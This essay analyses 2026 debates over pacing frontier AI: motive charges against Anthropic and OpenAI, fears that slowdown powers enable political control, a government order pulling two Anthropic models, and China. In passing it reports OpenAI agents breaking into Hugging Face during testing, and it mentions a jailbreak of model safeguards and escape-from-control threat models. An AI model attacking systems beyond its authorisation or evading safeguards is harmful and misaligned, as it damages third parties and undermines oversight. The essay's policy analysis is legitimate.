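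Two Senate Republicans opposed an antitrust exemption even for discussions (Mark, *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*, 2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request "a ruse" but proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, wanted Congress to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to police themselves (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). A law regulating AI could make an exemption unnecessary if it also required companies to slow down.

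## The charge that the proposals serve the companies or a party

In October, Trump administration officials called the companies' request for an antitrust waiver "moat-digging", repeating a suspicion that critics had voiced within hours of Amodei's September essay. The critics made three claims about motives, and each needs different evidence. They said that regulation would burden small rivals more than large companies, that the warnings were a way to sell products or shares, and that the timing was meant to help the Democrats in the midterm elections of 3 November.

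### The reactions of September

Trump rejected a slowdown on 13 September, the day after the essay appeared. He told reporters that the warnings were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces", which he did not identify, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He said "we can put guardrails" on AI, but he mainly wanted to stay ahead of China, because "whoever wins AI, wins".

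The next day Trump called the warnings "a hoax" in a phone call with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, also reports that Trump asked on social media when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". In another post he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Chitwood (2026), in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart*, quotes more of that post. In it, Trump mocked Amodei for posing as a "perfect little angel", said the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China.

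Other Republicans were more restrained. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States, and he wanted the companies to take the lead in making AI safer. Vice President JD Vance said the companies were "begging the government to regulate them", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

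*Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, called Amodei "the most annoying CEO in the country" and told tech leaders to "shut up and code". It mainly argued that cooperating with China on pacing would give up the American lead. It compared Amodei to Robert Oppenheimer, who wanted international control of atomic energy and whom President Truman dismissed as a "crybaby scientist". Truman's own government proposed international control at the United Nations in 1946, which weakens the comparison. The editorial also implied that Amodei was a phony but gave no evidence that he disbelieved his own warnings.

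### Sacks's challenge

The most developed criticism came from David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI adviser until March and still chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In a post the night after the essay appeared, he wrote that he could not see what the companies saw in their labs. If their unreleased models were frightening enough, he would support a decision to slow down, but they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Berkowitz reports that Sacks added that if they did not slow down, everyone would know the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Steven Sinofsky had already argued in July that the companies could just stop.

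Sacks also gave selfish reasons why the companies might slow down. They could face huge product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack, and customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. After the break-in at Hugging Face, he thought it was "simply good business" to give up some model capability for reliability. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he therefore wanted liability and market pressure to discipline the companies, rather than a government approval process.

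Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it works poorly for the largest disasters. A company that can pay at most $100 billion would pay the same amount whether its agents caused $100 billion or $500 billion of damage, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger loss. Amodei has forecast a botnet that causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is in this range. Market pressure can also fall short because the victims may not be customers, as when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which was not using them.

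Sacks's worry that an approval process would replace liability is more convincing. In the United States, federal approval of some medical devices blocks many lawsuits over them, and an AI company might like similar protection. But a legislature can require tests and also keep liability. Constantin notes that from 9 December the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person need not prove negligence.

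The challenge is a lopsided test of the companies' motives. Sacks could call it good business if they slowed down and regulatory capture if they did not, so neither result would count as evidence that they meant what they said. It was still a fair way to find out whether they would give anything up, and TechRadar pointed out on 16 September that nobody had named a forthcoming model that would be delayed. Anthropic partly met the challenge on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next model.

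### Whether the rules would favour large companies

Sacks accused the companies of regulatory capture, saying they wanted rules that would lock in their early lead and hold back newer rivals. Compliance costs can have this effect because much of the expense of outside tests, auditors and security does not depend on a company's size. If the rules cost every developer $20 million a year, a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI would pay 0.2% of its budget, while a newcomer that spends $200 million would pay 10%.

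A law can avoid much of this problem by exempting small developers. Anthropic's June proposal sets a compute threshold, so a start-up whose models fall below it would not have to pay for the tests. The exemption would be less help to the few newcomers that could seriously compete with Anthropic, because they would have to cross the threshold to do so.

Unlike a compliance cost, a speed limit that only the leading companies are fast enough to reach makes them lose ground while others catch up, partly through distillation. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would have little reason to ask for such a rule. It would gain more from a fixed cap, which would stop rivals from overtaking it once it had reached the cap, or from a licence that officials could refuse to newcomers, such as the charter in Sanders's bill. The AI Futures Project's compute quotas would also favour whoever owned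 the most chips.

Trump and Sacks made nearly opposite claims about regulation. Trump said strict rules could bankrupt the companies, and Sacks said the companies wanted rules to protect them. Either claim could be true of some law, but Amodei's September outline was too vague to show which would be true of his proposal.

Better evidence of capture would be a threshold that caught particular rivals, immunity from lawsuits for any model that passed a test, or control by the leading companies over whoever wrote the tests. Critics have some evidence of such control. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), published in the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect, points to signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already setting up a self-regulatory standards organisation, and calls this "cartelization". On the right, *The 'AI Regulator'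 The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies* (Strom, 2026) complains that the companies were funding the push for regulation and would in effect regulate themselves.

Sacks also questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator Anthropic had invited in. METR's staff took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face break-in, which counts in their favour. But it is reasonable to worry about the independence of any assessor that relies on a company's goodwill for access. A law giving the assessor its own funding and a right of access would address that worry better than assurances from Anthropic.

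Amodei's position on state laws is some evidence against capture. Companies that want light regulation often ask Congress for a single national rule that overrides stricter state laws. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wrote in his November essay that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. But a company as large as Anthropic can cope with fifty sets of state rules more easily than a start-up can, so even this position might help it against smaller rivals.

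Berkowitz suggests a more defensive motive. He writes that, with the public turning against AI, publicly putting safety ahead of growth may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. This seems plausible for signatories such as Musk, who followed others in signing and promised nothing, but less so for Anthropic, which had been asking for mandatory tests since June.

### Whether the warnings were marketing

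When a company warns that its product is dangerously powerful, customers and investors also hear that it is powerful. Mark Riedl, the computing professor, had this effect in mind in June when he accused the large companies of jumping on a "hype train." Internal messages showing that companies planned the warnings as advertising would be strong evidence for the claim. It would also be strong evidence if a company frightened the public in essays while privately assuring investors that nothing would slow down.

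The timing of Anthropic's share offering somewhat supports the suspicion. Amodei's first essay appeared about two months before the company's stock market debut in November, and the second came less than two weeks after it, as Lotz notes. Even a small effect on investors' opinion can be worth a great deal to a company that is about to sell shares.

But the essays also gave investors reasons to pay less. Amodei told them that Anthropic should improve its products more slowly and that governments should be able to restrict those products. The subscribers who brought the *Buist* lawsuit argue that slower improvement makes the products less valuable. Warnings of danger can also persuade officials to act, so as advertising they carry an unusual risk of stopping sales. Garekar reports that in June the government made Anthropic suspend two models because it feared that users could get around their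 cybersecurity safeguards.

Anthropic's prospectus would be a better guide to its intentions than its share price, because a company is legally liable for misleading statements to investors. If Anthropic told investors to expect new models at the same pace while Amodei was calling for a slower one, the charge that his call is marketing would be much stronger.

Altman postponed OpenAI's share offering until at least 2027, NPR reports. If the company had warned the public in order to sell shares, it would presumably have gone ahead with the offering. Altman may have had other reasons to wait, such as doubts about the price OpenAI would get, so the postponement does not prove that his warnings were sincere.

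Wimbish and Dayen offer a different financial explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI were spending investors' money quickly, so a slowdown might have let them spend less without admitting they were short of money. In a television interview, Amodei had also called for the government and the public to "have a stake" in AI. Wimbish and Dayen read this as a request for taxpayers' money, though he may only have meant that the public should have a say.

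This theory is easier to test than the claim about advertising. A company that slowed down to save money should cancel orders for chips and data centres, whereas one that slowed down for safety should move staff and compute to safety research. Amodei promised to move staff and compute but gave no figures. Lack of money also explains Anthropic's conduct less well after it sold shares to the public, although it might have mattered in September.

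### Whether the timing served the Democrats

With the phrase "election-season psyop", Sacks accused the companies of trying to influence voters. Three days later he also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic shortly before the essay appeared (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Coxon had said that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade", and a senior Anthropic employee, Evan Hubinger, had publicly supported him.

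Democrats probably stood to gain. Data centres were unpopular, Trump had tied himself to the industry's growth, and Berkowitz wrote that legislators had realised "there are points to be won by cracking down". But politicians can take advantage of a warning even if nobody issued it to help them. To show that the companies planned the warning to help Democrats, Sacks would need evidence that the companies or Coxon had been in contact with a Democratic campaign before the resignation or the essay.

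The sequence of events fits his theory poorly. Hassabis and Amodei had said in January that they would like slower progress, Anthropic had asked for an option to pause in June, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reports that Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly. If Anthropic arranged Coxon's departure, it therefore arranged to be accused of irresponsibility weeks before it sold shares. Amodei also returned to the subject on 30 November, after the election.

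A Democratic conspiracy also seems unlikely given who supports a slowdown. Elon Musk, who endorsed the essay, had spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024. Anthropic, however, announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. The donation shows that Anthropic wanted to influence the election, but to promote a policy and not openly to help a party. Since Trump opposed that policy, the money may still have helped Democrats more.

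The parties did divide over regulation, though not cleanly:

| Politician | Party | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Republican | Rejects a slowdown and prefers voluntary reviews |
| Mike Johnson | Republican | Opposes a moratorium and wants companies to take the lead on safety |
| Jim Banks and Adam Schiff | Republican and Democrat | Proposed an antitrust exemption for sharing information about threats |
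| Kamala Harris | Democrat | Wants federal oversight and international agreements |
| Barack Obama | Democrat | Wants the public involved in decisions about AI |
| Greg Casar | Democrat | Introduced the bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence |
| Bernie Sanders | Independent, allied with the Democrats | Introduced the same bill in the Senate |

These positions all differ from Amodei's. Sanders and Casar want to go much further than he does, while Harris and Obama asked for public oversight, which a government could introduce without slowing AI development. Not everyone on the left welcomed the warnings. Wimbish and Dayen accused Democrats in Congress of panicking when they could use existing laws.

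### Why a selfish motive does not settle the question

Even if all three claims about motives were true, AI could still be dangerous and a slowdown could still help. In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco products, with the support of Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company. Smaller rivals complained that limits on advertising would preserve Philip Morris's lead. Their complaint was reasonable, but public health groups still supported the law because cigarettes kill people no matter which company sells the most.

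Motives matter more when outsiders have to take a company's word. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI poses a serious danger. If companies would always warn about a real danger and never invent one, a warning should raise that estimate to 100%. If they would warn in 90% of cases where the danger was real and in 60% of cases where it was not, the estimate should rise only to about 27%. If they would be equally likely to warn in both cases, it should stay at 20%. A motive to exaggerate can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence, but it gives the reader no reason to lower the estimate below 20%.

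The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack and METR's record of similar incidents depend less on the companies' honesty than Amodei's claim that AI is driving the acceleration in AI research does. Critics have better reason to discount his claim, at least until someone outside the companies has checked it.

The companies have mostly replied to the suspicion by pointing to what they have done. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-like access, and Amodei argues that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than essays, but they only partly counter Sacks's argument, since he had already said that slowing down would be good for business.

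Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. Huang sells chips, and a slower industry might buy fewer of them. AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) names him and Sacks as Trump's advisers on AI. Trump was relying on AI for economic growth. These interests do not refute their argument about China, just as Anthropic's share offering does not refute Amodei's argument about alignment.

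### Trump's position from September to December

Trump continued to reject limits through September. On 22 September he told the United Nations that he would encourage AI, which he had renamed "super intelligence", and not rein it in, according to *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026). Two days later he wrote that AI would be a big topic in his talks with Chinese president Xi Jinping in Washington, but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (The News International, 2026). The two leaders nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

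On 29 September Trump had lunch at the White House with Amodei, Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg and other executives. He promised that day never to "stifle the growth" of AI, which he expected to outdo the industrial revolution. But he announced that he and a large group of AI leaders had signed a voluntary accord that included internal and external reviews, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

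Within about two weeks of calling the danger a hoax, Trump had accepted external review, a weak version of the first step in Amodei's plan to address it. The voluntary accord also suited his earlier view that government should stay out of the way. A company could presumably leave it at any time, and reviews do not limit how fast anyone trains a model.

Trump's language changed more in November. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in China on 19 November, he said that AI's risks needed careful management but that Washington would resist measures that stifled the technology, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) also quotes him as saying that superintelligence "may be too super", and notes that China's record of the meeting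 gives little further detail.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed, among other things, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would restrict how armies use AI but not how quickly companies develop it. Trump had therefore moved from dismissing the danger to talking about managing it with China, but he still opposed the kind of domestic limits Amodei wanted.

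Anthropic's delay met part of Sacks's September demand, since the company slowed down without waiting for the government. But Amodei announced the delay in an essay that also asked for legislation, including mandatory tests and speed limits, and Sacks had told the companies to stop asking for an approval process.

In early December, the political balance was shifting in Amodei's favour. Lotz reported that power in Washington would soon partly change hands and that calls for new restrictions on AI were growing. Since Republicans had held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, any change would strengthen the Democrats. To pass a binding slowdown, they would still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

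## The charge that the power to slow AI is a power to control it

Some critics object to a binding slowdown even if everyone who proposes it is sincere, because somebody would have to enforce it. They include civil-liberties lawyers, academics and pro-growth writers such as Pethokoukis (2026), who complained in *AI frontier models as America's new frontier* that the "AI safety establishment" was already printing permission slips. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

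1. To enforce a slowdown, an authority must be able to see large training runs and forbid them.
2. An authority that can forbid a model can use that power to favour allies, punish critics or influence what models tell people.
3. Governments tend to keep powers they acquired in an emergency.
4. A slowdown could therefore give a government lasting control over a technology that more than a billion people use.

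The first claim is true of any binding slowdown. The others depend on how much discretion officials have and on who can overrule them.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor oppose central control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk. They argue that governments face a dilemma. Keeping advanced AI in a few hands that officials can watch helps if the main danger is a superintelligence that escapes control, but makes things worse if the main danger is people who use AI for terrorism, exploitation or attacks on democracy, because it concentrates power and weakens everyone else's defences.

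They therefore reject nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build models or bans on open weights. Because training keeps getting cheaper, they expect enforcement to need "increasingly draconian measures". They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

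The break-in at Hugging Face has weakened part of this case. Narayanan and Kapoor expected a dangerous system to fail in low-stakes settings long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. But OpenAI's agents attacked another company while OpenAI was still testing them. Reasonable people would now find it hard to deny that agents can do this, so rules about containing them meet Narayanan and Kapoor's standard better than rules that assume superintelligence is near.

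In a second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan list three features that make an intervention extraordinary: it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, it burdens people who would not be directly responsible for those harms, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Anthropic's June proposal for mandatory testing has the first feature. It has the second when the risk is cyberattacks or biological weapons, since someone other than the developer would misuse the model, but hardly when the risk is loss of control, since the developer would be responsible. The proposal lacks the third feature because Congress would have to pass it.

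They also ask anyone who wants such powers to say where they would stop, and warn of a "permanent expansion of government powers" as each new technology brings new demands. Amodei answers this only in part. He would limit blocking to four risks but leaves room for unspecified tougher measures later.

The historical evidence on whether such powers last is mixed. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back. But terrorist attacks with dynamite helped bring about the FBI's surveillance powers, which remain. Expiry dates do not always end such powers on time. Congress set several surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 to expire in 2005, then renewed some of them until 2020.

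### From watching data centres to watching people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) shows how an argument for prevention can lead to total surveillance. Bostrom compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Suppose someone discovers an easy way to destroy a city with common materials. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use it whatever the punishment, which would mean more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. To stop them all in advance, states would have to watch everyone. Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that people wear around their necks while AI monitors the recordings. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, the tags would cost less than 1% of the world's output.

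Bostrom argues that a civilisation may have to build the capacity for this system before it needs it, because a black ball might leave only days to react. He admits that even an unused system would bring a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". He does not say that states should build it, or whether its benefits would outweigh the danger of tyranny.

Slowing frontier AI currently needs far less surveillance, because inspectors can watch large data centres and leave everyone else alone. But a permanent limit on capability would require wider surveillance over time. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, after four years about four chips, instead of 320, could match a 90-day run at the draft treaty's present limit, and inspectors would have to search universities and small businesses. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of draconian enforcement is therefore convincing for a permanent ban.

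The charge is much less convincing when applied to pacing. If the capability limit rises as fast as algorithms improve, a developer needs as many chips as before to reach it, so inspectors only need to check large data centres. If the limit rises more slowly, smaller groups of chips would gradually become enough to reach it, but the change over a year or two would be modest.

The calls of June and July 2026 do share one feature with Bostrom's system. Anthropic and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the option to slow down, which means building the tools before anyone decides to use them. Bostrom defends this approach by arguing that a system people design carefully in calm times may prevent a worse one that a government improvises in a crisis. He also suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties would have to consent before the system could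 operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. For AI, this might let inspectors learn how many operations a cluster performed without seeing the model or its answers, which would make it harder for officials to punish a company for what its model says.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the American government improvised its own control on AI. Trump's 2 June executive order on pre-release reviews expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreigners, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

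Officials had acted after Amazon told them about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, and had given Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that officials allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions four days later.

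Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because officials acted after the release, without formal tests or agreed thresholds. A Harvard Law Review essay notes that the department's letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, connects the June order to an earlier dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", which would have barred government contractors from doing business with it, but a court suspended the designation. EFF considers the designation unconstitutional retaliation. It says the June order may have been either another punishment or a misguided security measure, but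 it calls export controls "uniquely susceptible to abuse".

Some evidence suggests that the order was a punishment. Lawfare reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. But Amazon, which raised the alarm, is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and the government also held up OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer. The case that officials used their power arbitrarily is stronger. They published no standard and no detailed reasons, so outsiders could not tell whether the order was a safety measure or revenge.

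This episode supports the critics' fear of political misuse, but it also shows that the government can block models without a licensing law. Several opponents of licensing drew that conclusion. Out of Control, a newsletter that had warned against formal licensing, called on Congress in *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* to pass a law with clear standards, transparent procedures and civilian control. Dean Ball made a similar case in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. He points out that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can reject a drug only for reasons Congress has listed, and that it must explain itself in writing and face appeals. Ball does not want an FDA for AI, but he wants rules that bind officials as well as companies.

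A new law would not achieve this if officials could still use the old ones. The Export Control Reform Act, which the Commerce Department cited in June, exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency actions, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to block a model on safety grounds. Otherwise, an official who disliked its requirements could go back to export controls.

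### When officials dislike a model's answers

A hypothetical federal AI office has the power to block any model it considers unsafe. A company submits a new model that is about as capable as two rivals already on sale. Users who ask it about the president's main economic policy get the answer that most economists think the policy has raised prices. The White House complains to the office.

The office could block the model for economic reasons without saying so. Its staff could look for a jailbreak, which they would probably find, and cite it as the reason.

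**Narrow criteria.** A law could allow the office to block a model only for specific dangers, such as helping people make biological weapons. Officials could then no longer cite the economic answers as a reason, but they could still exaggerate the jailbreak. So the law should also say how severe and likely the harm must be, and require the office to treat equally dangerous models alike. If the two rival models have the same weakness and remain on sale, the company has a strong case against the block.

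Independent testers would make it harder for the office to exaggerate a model's danger, provided the office could block a model only after an adverse finding. The testers would need secure funding and protection from dismissal. They would not prevent selective enforcement, because officials could order extra tests for companies they disliked.

A judge could compare the office's written reasons with the test results. But judges often defer to the government on national security, and lawsuits are slow. If the model was three months ahead of its rivals and the case took six months, the company could lose its lead before it won the case. A better rule would make each block lapse after, say, 30 days unless a judge extended it, so the government would have to prove its case quickly.

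Congress could set the office's authority to expire after two or three years unless renewed. Lawmakers might keep renewing it, as they did for years with parts of the PATRIOT Act, but the deadline would at least force a public debate about how the office had used its power.

Informal pressure is harder to prevent. An official could mention the economic answers at a meeting while the model was awaiting approval, and the company could quietly retrain it. No court would have an order to review, and users would not know why the answers had changed. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech the officials dislike, but a company that needs approval for its next model has little reason to sue. Publishing records of contacts between officials and companies would help. Embedded evaluators might also help if their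 job included reporting political pressure on a model's training.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that regulators should assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, instead of concentrating on releases. She worried that commercial pressure would rush any test required before a launch. Regular assessments would also weaken political pressure, since a company is most vulnerable to an official's displeasure when it is waiting for permission to launch.

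### What the 2026 proposals include

| Proposal | Grounds for action | Who assesses the model or company | When the power ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposals | Four named risks in June; more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in an October draft | A government agency or private testers that the government authorises | Amodei's June outline sets no date |
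| AI Futures Project | Use of chips, age of a model or estimated danger, depending on the option | Outside auditors or assessors | The full pause is temporary; the other options could last |
| Sanders's bill | Superintelligence and "precursor" abilities | A new federal department | The pause ends when the department is ready; the ban is permanent |

The October figures come from a confidential draft that Politico obtained, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). They would stop an official from blocking a model over a trivial jailbreak only if the law also specified how likely the damage had to be, because almost any model that is good at hacking could conceivably cause a billion dollars in damage. The high threshold would also benefit Anthropic by making its own models harder to block.

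Amodei's June outline does not specify its safeguards against political favouritism, but he is more specific elsewhere in the essay. He suggests that judges or a legal panel might control an off switch for autonomous weapons, and that anyone facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. The company in the example could use that right in its lawsuit, but this would not speed up the court's decision.

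Sanders's bill gives officials more room for abuse because it counts the ability to deceive people as a precursor of superintelligence. An official could call a model's unwelcome answer about economics a deception. The AI Futures Project's simplest rules leave much less room for this. An auditor enforcing a waiting period has to establish when a company finished training a model and whether staff are using it for AI research. The model's answers about economic policy are irrelevant. The group's preferred long-term system, a limit on estimated risk, would distinguish better between safe and dangerous models but give assessors far more discretion. A cruder rule may therefore be better if political misuse is the main worry.

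Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes another bill, which senators were negotiating in September. The draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Overriding state laws would concentrate authority, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor recommend having several regulators. More regulators would protect the company in the example only if several had to agree before blocking a model, because if each could block it alone, the company would have to please them all.

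### Whether a race would spread power more widely

Supporters of a slowdown reply that an unrestrained race concentrates power too. Amodei wrote in June that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He compared the danger from companies to the East India Company's rule over much of India, and said that an army of automated drones might obey unlawful orders that soldiers would refuse. When critics attacked his support for regulation in August, he replied that people outside Silicon Valley often see regulation as a limit on corporate power, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He added that both views were too simple, because the effect depends on what is in the regulation.

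Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, applies the concern about corporate power to Amodei himself. He thinks a race for customers and investment among a few unrestrained companies is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, and that Amodei's company is winning this race. He therefore opposes letting the industry regulate itself, however sincere Amodei may be.

How much a race concentrates power depends on whether the leader's advantage grows. Suppose AI research is accelerating itself so strongly that the leading company will reach an explosive jump in capability in 12 months, and its rival is three months behind. In a simple model of such growth, a company's capability is inversely proportional to the time it has left before the jump. The leader is now 1.25 times as capable as its rival (15/12). It will be twice as capable with three months left (6/3) and four times as capable with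 one month left (4/1). If both companies instead grew at the same steady percentage rate, the ratio would stay constant.

Kapoor and Narayanan think that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. If that continues, others will copy advances too quickly for any company or government to monopolise AI for long. A race would then spread power fairly widely, and restrictions would achieve little because others would soon match whatever the government had blocked. But if progress becomes explosive, a lead of a few months could be decisive, and the case for restraining the leader becomes much stronger. So people who disagree about the speed of AI progress will also tend to disagree about whether a race or a regulator is the greater threat to liberty.

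A race can also lead to government control, because a state that believes the strongest model will decide the next war has a strong reason to take over the company that builds it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* argues that AI companies' ability to bargain with governments was one of the main ways AI might still go well, and that the Pentagon dispute and the June order had weakened it. An authority that could delay a company's next model would weaken that ability further. However, nobody elected the companies, and their bargaining power protects the public only as long as they use it to refuse things like domestic surveillance.

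### Protection without a gatekeeper

The argument about concentrated power hardly applies to evaluators who cannot forbid anything. Karpf criticised METR's arrangement with Anthropic for its lack of penalties, but that lack is an advantage with respect to this concern, because METR cannot block a model whose answers it dislikes. Once a law attaches consequences to evaluators' findings, whoever appoints the evaluators gains some of the power that the critics fear.

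Ball would have elected politicians decide questions of value, such as how much catastrophic risk to accept, and competing private bodies under public supervision decide technical questions, such as how serious a jailbreak is. He takes the idea from Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of regulation, and Amodei's June proposal allows for a version of it. In the imaginary case, the White House would have to persuade a private body with a reputation to protect, instead of giving orders to its own staff. But if the government can withdraw that body's authorisation at will, it can put the same pressure on the body. Competition among such bodies also brings back the problem of companies looking for lenient assessors.

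Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society harder to damage. They want governments to pay security experts to find flaws in the software of hospitals, schools and power grids, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures give nobody power over a model's output, and they would still work if a dangerous model leaked or came from abroad. The software work could also limit the botnet that Amodei fears, since well-defended computers are harder to hijack.

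They offer less protection against systems that are much more capable than those defending against them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that one of their measures, encouraging open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend it cautiously for now and want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. A government may then need the power to restrict models at short notice. The June order shows what a government might do if Congress has not written the rules beforehand.

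## China and the prospects of an international slowdown

American rules on AI would not bind Chinese companies. Opponents of a slowdown say it would therefore give China the lead, and that developers Washington cannot regulate would build the dangerous systems anyway. Trump used this argument when he rejected Amodei's September proposal.

The objection is sound against a long American slowdown. If Chinese companies don't slow down, Americans cannot delay the arrival of any level of capability by more than their current lead, which Scher and colleagues put at about six months. The objection is weak against a delay of a few weeks, which would leave most of that lead intact, and against the use of outside evaluators, who need not delay anything. For a slowdown of a year or two, whether the objection holds depends on whether China would slow down as well.

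Amodei largely accepts this. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China did not slow down too, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes "the other guy is going to slow down too". Cooperation in the assurance game depends on the same condition, which applies to Chinese beliefs about the United States as much as to American beliefs about China.

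### What Chinese officials and official media have said

Xi Jinping, who leads both the Communist Party and the state, set out China's general position in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, titled "Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance" (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). In Chinese diplomacy, "just and equitable" usually means that developing countries have a say and that no country can shut others out. Six weeks earlier, ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning had said that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry" (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026*, 2026).

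The harshest reply to Amodei's September essay came from the Global Times, a tabloid published by the Communist Party's main newspaper, People's Daily. Its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said Amodei's real aim was to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global governance. Some Western coverage, including TechRadar's, attributed the phrase to Beijing. But the Global Times is often blunter than the government, and its editorials are better evidence of what the party lets people argue than of what it has decided.

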